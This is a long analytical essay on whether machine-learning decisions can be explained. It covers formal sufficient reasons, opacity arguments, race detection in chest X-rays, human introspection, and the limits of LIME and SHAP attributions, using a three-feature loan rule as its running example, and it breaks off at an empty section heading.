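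For trees and networks, the task in the last row is easier for the model as a whole than for a single case, but this doesn't show that understanding a whole network is easier than explaining one decision. Only one set with nothing superfluous fixes the outcome in every case, so an analyst can find it by deleting features one at a time, in any order. But this set is just the list of features that ever make a difference. For the loan rule it is {I, D, A}, which doesn't explain why the applicant was refused. Other questions are easier to answer for a single case. To find out whether one yes/no feature was *necessary* to an outcome, meaning that it belongs to every sufficient reason, an analyst flips it and runs the network once. Establishing that it is necessary in every possible case is coNP-complete.

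A reason that is easy to find may still be too long to be useful. The film-review classifier is linear, so a computer can quickly find the smallest set of features that fixes the label of the 400-word review. These features include the absence of words as well as their presence. Because the sum was only +1, a few extra negative words would have reversed the label, so the set must list nearly all the negative words that the reviewer left out. If half of the 9,600 missing words have negative weights of ordinary size, the set lists thousands of words.

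Researchers have tried to shorten reasons by giving up certainty. A set of features counts as a reason if fixing them keeps the outcome the same with at least a chosen probability. Suppose each unfixed feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With I=0 fixed, the lender refuses in three cases out of four, so insufficient income alone is a 75 per cent reason for the refusal. But fixing another of the applicant's features can also lower the probability. For example, the lender also refuses an applicant with I=1, D=0, A=0, but fixing I=1 lowers the probability of refusal from a half to a quarter. A search that drops one feature at a time may therefore stop before it finds a shorter reason.

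Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, compare explaining a single outcome with explaining the whole model. For a single outcome, finding a probabilistic reason with no superfluous features is NP-hard, even with a decision tree. For the whole model, they average the probability across all cases, and fixing another feature never lowers that average. For the loan rule, the average is 1/2 with nothing fixed, 5/8 with one feature, 3/4 with two and 1 with all three. Because the average never falls, the search for a reason with no superfluous features becomes feasible even for networks, provided that a fixed set of records stands in for the population. For a single outcome of a network, they prove that no efficient method can guarantee to come within any fixed factor of the shortest reason, unless P = NP (that is, unless NP problems can be solved efficiently).

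These results concern the worst case, as Barceló and colleagues note about their own. They also do not claim that computational difficulty is the right measure of what people can understand. The lender's network may be easy to explain even if its class of networks is hard to explain in general. An analyst who wants certainty, but will accept a reason that isn't the shortest, needs only one check per feature, which verification software can often do.

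Practice so far supports the objection only in part. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, use a weaker standard than a sufficient reason, letting each free feature vary only within a set distance of its actual value. Even so, they report that the best explanations of this kind are hard to compute for networks with more than tens of nonlinear units. For a handwritten-digit classifier with about 230,000 such units, the explanation they could compute covered much of the image. This was partly because the software ran out of time on many pixels, and the standard procedure counts every undecided pixel as part of the explanation.

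One proposal is to list undecided features separately and let them vary in later checks. In a small example using a medical record with nine features, the standard procedure returned features 6, 7 and 9, but included two of them only because time had run out. The new procedure returned 6, 8 and 9 and left 7 undecided. Feature 8 went from irrelevant to relevant although neither the network nor the patient had changed. On the digit image, the new procedure picked out a small group of pixels that could change the answer, and these formed a recognisable change to the digit.

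### Missing concepts

A specialist who has found what determined a decision may still be unable to put it into words. Explanations rely on concepts that speaker and hearer share, and nothing in training favours quantities in the model that match those concepts. The decision may therefore depend on something that has no name.

However, people can invent names for combinations of features. "Debt-to-income ratio" combines two, and once somebody has defined it, a lender can use it in a letter. A combination of 200 features with 200 different weights could have a name too, but the applicant wouldn't understand it without the definition, which is too long for her to take in. Søgaard would again call this a problem of size.

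Some strange quantities have short definitions. For example, a network might refuse any loan applicant whose income, divided by the last three digits of their phone number, is below 40. An applicant can follow this rule and check it against her own figures. She would still protest, and rightly, because she can't see why her phone number should matter. The lender has told her exactly what produced the refusal but hasn't justified it. The missing-concepts argument seems to get much of its force from these two sources, and the rest from the time it takes people to learn a new concept.

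Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, makes the stronger claim that there is some opacity no expert can remove. He distinguishes three levels. Under *shallow* opacity, the person affected does not know how the system reached its output, but the institution could find out and tell her. Under *standard* opacity, the analysts don't know either. Under *deep* opacity, the analysts cannot know what the system might do.

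Müller uses privacy to argue for the deepest level of opacity. An analyst may want to know whether a set of records contains personal information, or whether someone could work out whom an anonymous record describes. She can establish what today's methods reveal about the records, but not what future methods will reveal or what will emerge when somebody combines the records with others. So nobody can promise the people in the records that they will stay anonymous.

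This doesn't carry over to a past decision. The network's parameters and input were fixed when it refused the adult, so no future discovery will alter the calculation. A better method of analysis would only help the specialist. Even for privacy, "cannot possibly" is too strong. Müller describes *differential privacy*, which adds calibrated noise so that no combination of queries to a database should expose an individual. In one version, a coin toss decides whether each person answers truthfully or at random, so a record of everyone's true answers never exists. He concludes that avoiding deep opacity would demand massive changes to data science but is "not impossible".

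The kind of opacity that affects specialists is standard opacity, which Müller describes inconsistently. He first says that it concerns what experts can know "even after research", but later describes it as something an expert can overcome. He supports the first statement mainly with reports that people who build networks do not know how the networks work. These reports show that people don't know now, but not that they could never find out.

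### Is inscrutability a choice?

In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that it is a mistake to focus so much on a system's mechanism. People build software for a purpose and decide that it is good enough for that purpose before they use it, so they can say what it is for, which alternatives they rejected and how they tested it. Outsiders can also compare its inputs with its outputs. The news organisation ProPublica did this for COMPAS, a tool that rates arrestees' risk of re-arrest, and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll argues that calling a system inscrutable hides a choice by the people who run it, who could have designed it differently or disclosed more.

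Kroll's credit example supports this view. A model might learn that well-dressed borrowers repay more often. Nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, so competent reviewers should reject the model, and they can see that without tracing any individual decision. Kroll also argues that developers can make any system reproducible, even one that uses randomness, so a lender has no excuse for being unable to repeat the run that led to a refusal.

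But the scrambling program meets most of these demands. Its designer can state its purpose, publish the rule, test it on a million records and reproduce every run, yet she still can't give a refused applicant a reason shorter than the run itself. Kroll largely accepts this. He writes that a right to explanation fails to help people understand particular decisions, and he wants policy to focus on how developers design and validate their systems. He also concedes that audits may not uncover a system's full mechanism. His argument does show that the lender is responsible for choosing a system whose decisions it can't explain, but the applicant still doesn't know why she was refused.

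### Brevity against faithfulness

One response to all these difficulties is to settle for an approximation. Søgaard compares explaining a network to summarising a long novel: a one-page summary leaves out a great deal, and a half-page summary leaves out more. Extracting a smaller network does not go far enough. Researchers can sometimes remove 19 out of every 20 parameters with little loss of performance, but a network that had a million still has 50,000. Søgaard proposes choosing the approximation that minimises

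(disagreement with the original model) + λ × (size of the approximation),

where λ expresses how much the user values brevity.

The loan rule covers eight possible applicants. We measure a summary's disagreement with the rule by how many applicants it gets wrong, and its size by how many features it uses. The full rule uses three features and makes no errors, so its total is 3λ. The summary "refuse anyone with insufficient income" uses one feature and is wrong about two applicants, so its total is 2 + λ. "Refuse everyone" uses no features and is wrong about four applicants, so its total is 4. The full rule is therefore the best summary when λ is below 1, the income summary is best when λ is between 1 and 2, and "refuse everyone" is best when λ is above 2.

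Both shorter summaries give the correct result for the refused applicant, but neither explains it accurately. "Refuse anyone with insufficient income" implies that her income alone decided the outcome, but she would have received the loan on the same income with low debt and more than ten years to retirement. Søgaard's formula compares only outputs, so it can give a high score to an unfaithful approximation that reaches the right result on the wrong grounds.

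How much a short explanation leaves out also differs from case to case. One sentence can fully explain the decision about the review with three recognised words, but as far as anyone knows, a short account of the scrambling program would do little better than a guess. Complete explanations can also be very long. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that explains a network's decision with a logical formula. These formulas are far more complex than the explanations from VeriX, an earlier verification-based method. A VeriX explanation takes up a few kilobytes, while a single formula can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes. The plain text of a long novel takes up about one megabyte.

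## What specialists can and cannot explain in practice

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, including X-rays. The networks did this very well, although radiologists have long assumed that an X-ray does not show a patient's race. The team included radiologists and computer scientists and had both the networks and the images, but they could not find out which image features the networks relied on.

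### Race in X-rays

The chest X-rays came from three collections, with about 680,000 images of 209,000 patients. The researchers measured success by the *AUC*, which is the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen Black patient, for example, a higher score for "Black" than a randomly chosen patient of another race. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The networks' AUCs were between 0.94 and 0.99 on new images from the collection they were trained on, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on the other two. Similar networks reached 0.92 on neck X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms. Gichoya and colleagues do not report any test of radiologists on these images, so their comparison with humans rests on what they call a "widely held, but tacit, belief".

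They then tested the obvious explanations.

| Suspected cue | What the researchers did | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Predicted race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Predicted race from the diagnoses alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Disease | Tested a network on X-rays with no abnormal findings | 0.91–0.95 |
| Bone density | Removed the brightest parts of the images | 0.94–0.96 |
| Several at once | Predicted race from age, sex, disease and build | 0.64–0.65 |

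The researchers also trained some networks on X-rays filtered to keep only fine detail. These networks still predicted race well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. One ninth of an image was usually enough to predict race. When the researchers covered the regions that a heatmap had marked as important, the AUC fell, but not below 0.67.

Some of these tests show that a cue is too weak to identify race alone, and others show that a network can identify race without it. Neither result means that the cue played no part. The refused loan applicant's income, for instance, contributed to her refusal even though changing it alone would not have got her the loan. In several experiments the researchers also trained a new network on the altered images. If the new network succeeds with fine detail alone, fine detail must carry information about race,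 but the original network may still have relied on coarse structure. Gichoya and colleagues accept that many cues together could account for part of the result.

A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, which fits badly with the other figures. The network may have had less to learn from, since balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, but the result makes it harder to rule out disease as a cue.

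### What later work has explained

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues built an image generator that can redraw an X-ray with one visual attribute strengthened or weakened (*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, 2023). They picked out the attributes that most changed a race classifier's output and showed them to a panel that included a radiologist, engineers and social scientists. The score for Black race rose when the bones were more conspicuous and fell when the upper lungs were larger or the collarbones sat higher relative to the lungs.

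The panel thought that the lungs and the collarbones were probably confounders, meaning features that are associated with race in these data for some other reason. Collarbones sit higher in X-rays taken at the bedside with a portable machine. In the training data, the ratio of White to Black patients was higher among bedside-type images than among standard ones. The panel had expected the opposite, because Black patients are in hospital more often. The type of image, at least, does not seem to have been independent of race. Gichoya and colleagues had argued that the patients in two of their collections were imaged by the same processes, "presumably independently of race", and one of those collections came from the MIMIC hospital records that Lang and colleagues also used.

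Other work also links the recognition of race to how hospitals produce the images. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that an X-ray's technical settings affect the recognition of race, and that correcting for them reduces underdiagnosis bias, where a model misses disease more often in some groups than in others. Shen, Zhang and colleagues go further in *RadDiff* (2026), claiming that models tell racial groups apart by such differences and not by anatomy. That contradicts Gichoya and colleagues' finding that networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment could still predict race.

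The evidence in *RadDiff* is too weak to settle the matter. RadDiff is a program that compares two large sets of X-rays. A language model proposes differences after seeing 20 images from each set, and a second model scores how well each proposal separates the full sets. On 57 pairs of sets for which radiologists had confirmed the true difference, RadDiff's top answer was right 47 per cent of the time, and only 23 per cent on the hardest pairs. Even when a difference between two sets of images is real, a race classifier may not use it.

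Removing the suspected cues has had mixed results. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) measures how well race can be predicted from networks that diagnose chest X-rays. On images from outside the training collection, cropping to the lungs lowered the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.593, and masking everything except the lungs lowered it to 0.566. Neither step made much difference on images from the training collection. Masking also made the diagnoses less accurate and did not narrow the gap in diagnostic accuracy between racial groups, which was 0.078 before and 0.079 after.

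Race is also harder to predict from some kinds of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports accurate predictions of age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but much weaker predictions of race that did not generalize well to other institutions. Its experiments suggest that the networks predicted race through known confounders.

Specialists can therefore name several cues that probably contribute, which Gichoya and colleagues could not do in 2022. They still can't say why the network labelled a particular patient as Black from an X-ray. Lang and colleagues say that their method helps people understand models and datasets, but may not show why a model gives a particular output. For some attributes, their experts could see the change in the redrawn image but could not describe it, which partly supports the argument from missing concepts.

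A patient will usually care more about whether race influenced a diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict race, and they conclude that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups. Their experiments don't test that conclusion, because a network trained to detect pneumonia could contain the same information without using it. The disparities that other researchers had found in diagnostic models make the suspicion reasonable, but they could have other causes.

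### Specialists with explanation tools

Gichoya and colleagues had time to run dozens of experiments for their research, but people who build or use models at work usually rely on ready-made tools.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied how data scientists used two interpretability tools: a type of model simple enough to read from its plots, and SHAP, a feature-attribution method. The researchers planted common faults in a dataset on people's incomes, watched 11 data scientists work with it, and then surveyed another 197. For one fault, they replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age, 38, so the plots showed a jump in predicted income at 38. Some participants saw the jump and found a reason for it instead of suspecting the data. Few could accurately describe what the plots showed, and many trusted the tools more than they should have.

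The tools in that experiment worked correctly. The jump at 38 was in the model, and a data scientist who understood the plot could have used it to find the fault. The study therefore shows only that displaying a correct explanation was not enough, not that the models were impossible to explain. It also describes practice in 2020, and data scientists may have become better at reading these plots since.

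*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment with 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without help, they were right 73 per cent of the time. Predictions from a sound model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if a heatmap showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

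The researchers also prepared biased models, including one that tended to predict pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. When heatmaps accompanied these predictions, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant difference. The heatmaps should have helped, since they highlighted parts of the image that had nothing to do with the disease.

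A heatmap shows which parts of an image a model was sensitive to, but the clinician must work out why. A written explanation such as "this model predicts pneumonia because the patient is over 80" might have worked much better, but the experiment did not test one. The experiment is still evidence against a common defence of opaque models in medicine, that a doctor who sees the explanation will catch the model's mistakes. Spotting a biased model from a heatmap requires a different skill from the clinicians' expertise on lungs.

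### Concepts from a chess program

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) asked whether strong players could learn something from AlphaZero that was new to human chess.

AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, preferring some and rejecting others. Its network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for directions in the space of these lists along which positions from the preferred continuation scored higher than those from the rejected ones, and treated each direction as a candidate concept. They discarded most candidates, keeping only those that were both teachable and new. A concept was teachable if a weaker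 version of the network, after studying examples of it, became better at choosing AlphaZero's move in positions it had not studied. A concept was new if it fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human games.

In the last stage, four leading grandmasters tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in such positions, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. But the sample was very small, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the concepts rather than from practice or a general willingness to consider strange moves.

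Still, the result weakens the argument from missing concepts. People can learn a network's concept before it has a name, and examples may teach it when a definition cannot. However, the pupils were among the best players in the world, and a loan applicant will not study dozens of past refusals to understand her own.

The experiment provides less evidence about single moves. A grandmaster who has learned a concept may find AlphaZero's move and give a good reason for it. Her reason justifies the move by showing why it is strong, but AlphaZero may have chosen it on other grounds, because the move came out of a search over many positions and one concept is unlikely to account for all of it. To explain the move, the researchers would have to show that suppressing the concept in that position would have changed what AlphaZero played. Justifications are also unusually easy to test in chess, because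 players can play on from the move, whereas nobody finds out whether an applicant refused by a lender would have repaid.

### Opaque compared with what?

Søgaard points out that opacity matters in practice only if there is a transparent alternative. If a lender does not use a neural network, a person will probably make the decision, and Søgaard doubts that people are transparent.

There is good evidence that people can be wrong about why they chose something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 people chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right nearly four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when asked. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*,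 Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They sometimes used sleight of hand to give the person the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Most people did not notice the switch and explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing details that only the rejected face had.

Little depended on these choices, and the participants had no rule to follow. A clerk who applies the three-feature loan rule by hand can correctly report why he refused someone. But professional judgement is often more like choosing the stockings than applying the rule. A loan officer may take to a well-dressed applicant within seconds and find the financial reasons afterwards. Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. A 2018 research review by McEwen and colleagues concluded that prejudicial publicity affects judges and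 jurors in similar ways.

Søgaard gives the example of Mary, a doctor who has treated many patients with sleep apnoea, all of whom happened to have bushy eyebrows. Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, comes to her because his breathing is shallow at night, and she diagnoses sleep apnoea. He notices that she keeps looking at his eyebrows and complains to the National Board of Health. The board cannot settle the matter by asking Mary, because she may not know she has this bias and may have forgotten the patients who gave it to her.

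Søgaard argues that the board would be better off with a network, because every calculation behind the diagnosis is explicit and could be printed out. The board could also have the training history if the developers kept it. Nobody can get either from Mary without something like mind-reading. He concludes that networks are less opaque than people in practice, but allows that we may prefer a human doctor for other reasons, such as legal status or the patient's dignity.

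A printout alone would help the board no more than it helped the specialist with the refused adult. The network's advantage is that the board can run the same diagnosis again with thinner eyebrows and everything else unchanged. The board cannot do this with Mary, because she will remember Eric. It could send her actors with the same complaint and different eyebrows, but that would show her general tendency, not what influenced her on the day. Rerunning the network gives evidence about Eric's case, but not a complete explanation. If his symptoms and his eyebrows were each enough for the diagnosis, thinning the eyebrows would change nothing.

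### The charge of a double standard

Some philosophers conclude that critics of opaque models apply a double standard. In 2018 the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence said it was unacceptable to use a system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. No court requires this of a judge. Judges and officials explain their decisions by saying what they believed and what they were trying to achieve, usually in a few sentences about the factors that mattered most. They don't describe the processes in their brains, and their reasons may conceal motives they don't know they have. These philosophers argue that if such reasons are good enough from people, a similar summary should be good enough from a machine, and that a stricter rule could keep more accurate systems out of medicine and the courts.

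This is partly right, since a list of the network's parameters would help an applicant no more than a scan of the loan officer's brain. The harder question is whether a machine's summary serves the same purpose as a person's reasons.

A person who gives a reason for a decision takes on a commitment. If a judge says that she reduced a sentence because the defendant was young, lawyers will expect her to treat the next young defendant similarly, and a higher court can overturn the sentence if the reason is a bad one. Her stated reason commits her even if something else also influenced her. A post-hoc explanation of a lender's network, however, commits nobody unless the lender agrees to stand by it, and the network may treat the next similar applicant quite differently.

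The number of people affected also matters. Mary's eyebrow bias harms some of her own patients, and other doctors are unlikely to share it. A network with the same bias would repeat it in every hospital that used the network, so society has more reason to look for the bias there. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in certain situations, such as automated transport.

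People also know roughly how other people make mistakes. Eric could suspect Mary because he knows that doctors notice faces and that habits form by accident. Radiologists had no comparable knowledge of the race classifiers, and even a team of specialists could not guess which cues to look for.

Defenders of equal treatment can fairly answer that the evidence about stockings and judges is a reason for regulators to ask more of people. But that evidence doesn't make any network's decision easier to explain. Because people misreport their reasons, an applicant who insists on a human loan officer may get an explanation that sounds better but is no more faithful. She does gain someone she can question and who has to answer for the reason he gives.

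## Feature attributions: giving each input a share in the decision

One of the most common ways to explain a single decision is a *feature attribution*, which gives each feature a number for its share in the outcome. A negative number means the feature pushed the model's output down. The heatmaps in the hospital experiment were also attributions, with a number for each part of the X-ray. An applicant can read a list of these numbers quickly, but she can't see the choices that went into calculating them.

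### Fitting a simple model around the case

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) relies on the idea that a curved decision boundary looks almost flat from close up. The analyst makes many altered copies of the case and runs the model on each. The analyst then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily, and uses the sum's weights as the explanation.

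The analyst has to choose how closely the copies must resemble the applicant, and the weights can depend on that choice. The refused applicant has three 0s. If the copies differ from her in at most one feature, the lender refuses all of them, so the best-fitting sum gives every feature a weight of 0. If the copies are all eight possible applicants, counted equally, every feature gets a weight of 1/2, because having a 1 there raises the chance of approval from one in four to three in four. The zeros correctly reflect that no single change would get her the loan, and the halves correctly reflect that all three features matter to the rule as a whole. She could not work out from either list of weights that she needs two 1s.

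### The Shapley value

SHAP, the best-known attribution method, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. SHAP applies the formula to features, giving each one a share of the difference between the model's output for this case and a comparison output.

Let x be the case, x′ the comparison and N the set of all n features. For any set S of features, define

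v(S) = f(x on S, x′ elsewhere).

This is the model's output for a hybrid that takes the features in S from the case and the others from the comparison. The Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain j. The second bracket is the change in output when j switches from the comparison's value to the case's, after the features in S have already switched. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S switch before j. So φⱼ is the average change that j makes when the features switch one at a time, over every possible order.

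The loan rule's three inputs can be switched in six orders. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0. In every order, an approved applicant with I=1, D=1, A=1 keeps the loan after the first switch, because she still has two 1s, and loses it after the second. An approved older applicant with I=1, D=1, A=0 loses the loan as soon as either income or debt is switched. Switching age does nothing, because both applicants being compared have A=0.

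| Order of switching | Loses the loan, starting from (1, 1, 1) | Loses the loan, starting from (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| I, D, A | D | I |
| I, A, D | A | I |
| D, I, A | I | D |
| D, A, I | A | D |
| A, I, D | I | I |
| A, D, I | D | D |

In the first comparison, each feature is decisive in two of the six orders, so each has a share of −1/3. In the second, income and debt have shares of −1/2 each and age has 0. Both results are correct. The older applicant is as close to retirement as the refused one, so age cannot explain their different outcomes. But the rule does count nearness to retirement against people, and a lender that chooses the second comparison never has to mention this. If the lender compared her with another refused applicant, who had sufficient income but 0 for the other two features, every share would be 0 because there would be no difference in outcome to divide.

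SHAP usually averages over many comparison cases, often past records. Each feature's share is −1/6 when the comparison cases are all eight possible applicants, counted equally. An average is harder to rig than a single hand-picked comparison, but somebody still chooses the records. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) lists that choice among the ways a provider could manipulate an explanation.

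When features are correlated, some hybrids describe people who could hardly exist, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job. An analyst can avoid them by defining v(S) as the average output over realistic cases that match the applicant on S, but this can give a share to a feature that the model never uses. Suppose a lender decides on income alone. Half of its past borrowers had sufficient income, and these were exactly the ones with more than ten years to retirement. For a refused applicant with I=0 and A=0, mixing her features with those of past borrowers gives income −1/2 and age 0, while averaging over matching cases gives each of them −1/4. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that fixing mathematical problems with these values adds complications, such as a need for causal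 reasoning.

SHAP's defenders usually appeal to the axioms that Shapley values satisfy. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) lists four. The shares add up to the whole difference (efficiency), features that contribute equally get equal shares (symmetry), a feature that never changes v gets nothing (dummy), and the shares for the sum of two models are the sums of their shares (additivity). Once v is fixed, Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies all four. But the axioms don't help anyone choose v, and that choice determined whether age appeared in the explanation.

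### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 21 had often found that methods disagreed about the same prediction. One interviewee had seen one method show bankruptcy counting towards a loan refusal while another showed it counting against the refusal.

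The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. For a network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs gave fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words the same rank. But LIME and SHAP agreed well on photographs when the features were large patches of the picture. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolved such conflicts, in 86 per cent of responses they either relied on a rule of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know.

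Two methods can disagree even when both work correctly. For the refused applicant, LIME with close copies gives three 0s, while SHAP can give three shares of −1/3. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that asking which of two attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That seems too generous to the methods. If the applicant wants to know whether paying off her debt alone would get her the loan, the answer is no, and a share of −1/3 could easily mislead her.

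A single method can also give different explanations of the same case. LIME makes its altered copies at random, so two runs can differ. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that recoding numerical features into three bands typically moved about 5 per cent of SHAP's total attribution, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking. With five or more bands, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between two runs without recoding. The top three features stayed the same throughout, so someone who read only those would have missed the changes.

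Agreement between attribution methods is also weak evidence that they are right. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) warns that methods can be wrong together. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), LIME ranked the same feature first for 27 similarly accurate models on practically every wine in a test set. The paper treats this as a lack of variety in LIME's explanations, not as confirmation that they are right.

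Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, kept the method fixed and varied the model. The study compared SHAP's rankings of the inputs between models that made the same predictions, with 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4 per cent of the comparisons, the correlation between the rankings was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Rankings agreed less between models of different types, such as linear models and collections of decision trees, than between models of the same type. Each explanation may still be faithful to its own model. For example, when the refused applicant is compared with the applicant who has three 1s, income has a share of −1 under the income-only rule and −1/3 under the three-feature rule, and both shares are correct for their respective rules.

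### What the shares cannot reveal

Different rules can also produce identical shares. Suppose the lender instead approved anyone with at least one 1, or only people with three. Under either rule, the refused applicant would again have −1/3 for each feature when compared with the applicant who has all three. To be approved, she would need one change under the first rule, two under the lender's actual rule and three under the strictest, but she can't tell from the shares which rule the lender used.

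*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result about methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the shares add up to the output for the case minus the average output over the comparison cases. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the share it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which moves in a straight line from a comparison case to the case being explained and adds up each feature's effect along the way.

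The theorem assumes that the feature in question can vary continuously around the case, and that some of the comparison cases lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. It also assumes a class of models rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple straight-line pieces further away, which ordinary neural networks can do. Now take any two behaviours that a user might want to tell apart, such as an output that rises with income near the applicant's own and one that falls. For every test that uses only the attribution,

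specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

*Sensitivity* is the probability that the test detects the second behaviour when it is present, and *specificity* is the probability that the test does not report the second behaviour when the first is present. Each is calculated for the model on which it is lowest. Tossing a coin instead of using the attribution would give 1/2 for both, which already reaches the limit.

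Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone. It gives 0.5 to an applicant who earns 30,000 and 0.8 to a comparison applicant who earns 60,000. Completeness fixes income's share at −0.3, whatever the model does between those two incomes. The score may climb steadily, or it may dip to 0.4 at 35,000 and then climb. Earning 5,000 more would help the first applicant if the score climbs steadily and hurt her if it dips, but the attribution is the same. A share of zero can also mislead, because the model may still react to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trials study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results.

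The theorem doesn't cover the loan rule, because the rule's features take only two values. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and networks trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the plain gradient (the slope of the output as a feature changes slightly) sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did on images.

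If the model is linear, attributions recover its behaviour exactly, and the gradient is reliable for tiny changes to the inputs of other models too. A blog post, *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023), argues that such guarantees hold mainly in simple settings, and anyone can indeed read a short weighted sum without SHAP. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on many altered inputs. In their example, a model has ten features and its output cannot change faster than its inputs. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a 5 per cent change in the features matters, with no false alarms and a success rate above 90 per cent. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is practical only for a few features at a time.

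### Irrelevant features with high scores

Other critics object to the order in which SHAP ranks features. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features.

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

The case to explain is the top row. Whenever the first feature is 1, the output is 1, so the first feature is a sufficient reason by itself and the second is irrelevant. v(S) is the average output over the rows that match the case on the features in S. It is 3/4 with nothing fixed, 1 with the first feature fixed, 5/4 with the second fixed, and 1 with both fixed. The first feature's share is therefore ½(1 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 5/4) = 0, and the second's is ½(5/4 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4, so all the credit goes to the irrelevant feature. *A Refutation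 of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can also outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of variables.

A defender of SHAP can reply that it is meant to divide up the gap between this output and the average, and that it does so correctly. Someone who knew nothing about the case would raise their estimate from 3/4 to 5/4 on learning the second feature's value. This reply describes the score fairly, but it concedes that the score does not identify what guaranteed the outcome. One could also suspect that the problem comes from the critics' definition of an explanation. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that most of the critics' examples have only one irreducible explanation, so asking for the smallest one instead would change nothing in those cases.

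The critics have since narrowed their criticism. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* attributes the fault to SHAP's choice of v, not to Shapley's formula, and Létoffé and colleagues describe a replacement based on which features are enough to fix the outcome. In a simple version of this idea, v(S) is 1 if S fixes the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. The first feature in the example then gets 1 and the second 0. The refused applicant's features get 1/3 each without any comparison applicant, so the lender can't remove age from the explanation by choosing one. However, checking whether a set fixes a network's outcome can take far too long, and the shares are still the same for all three versions of the loan rule.

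### What the applicant learns from her shares

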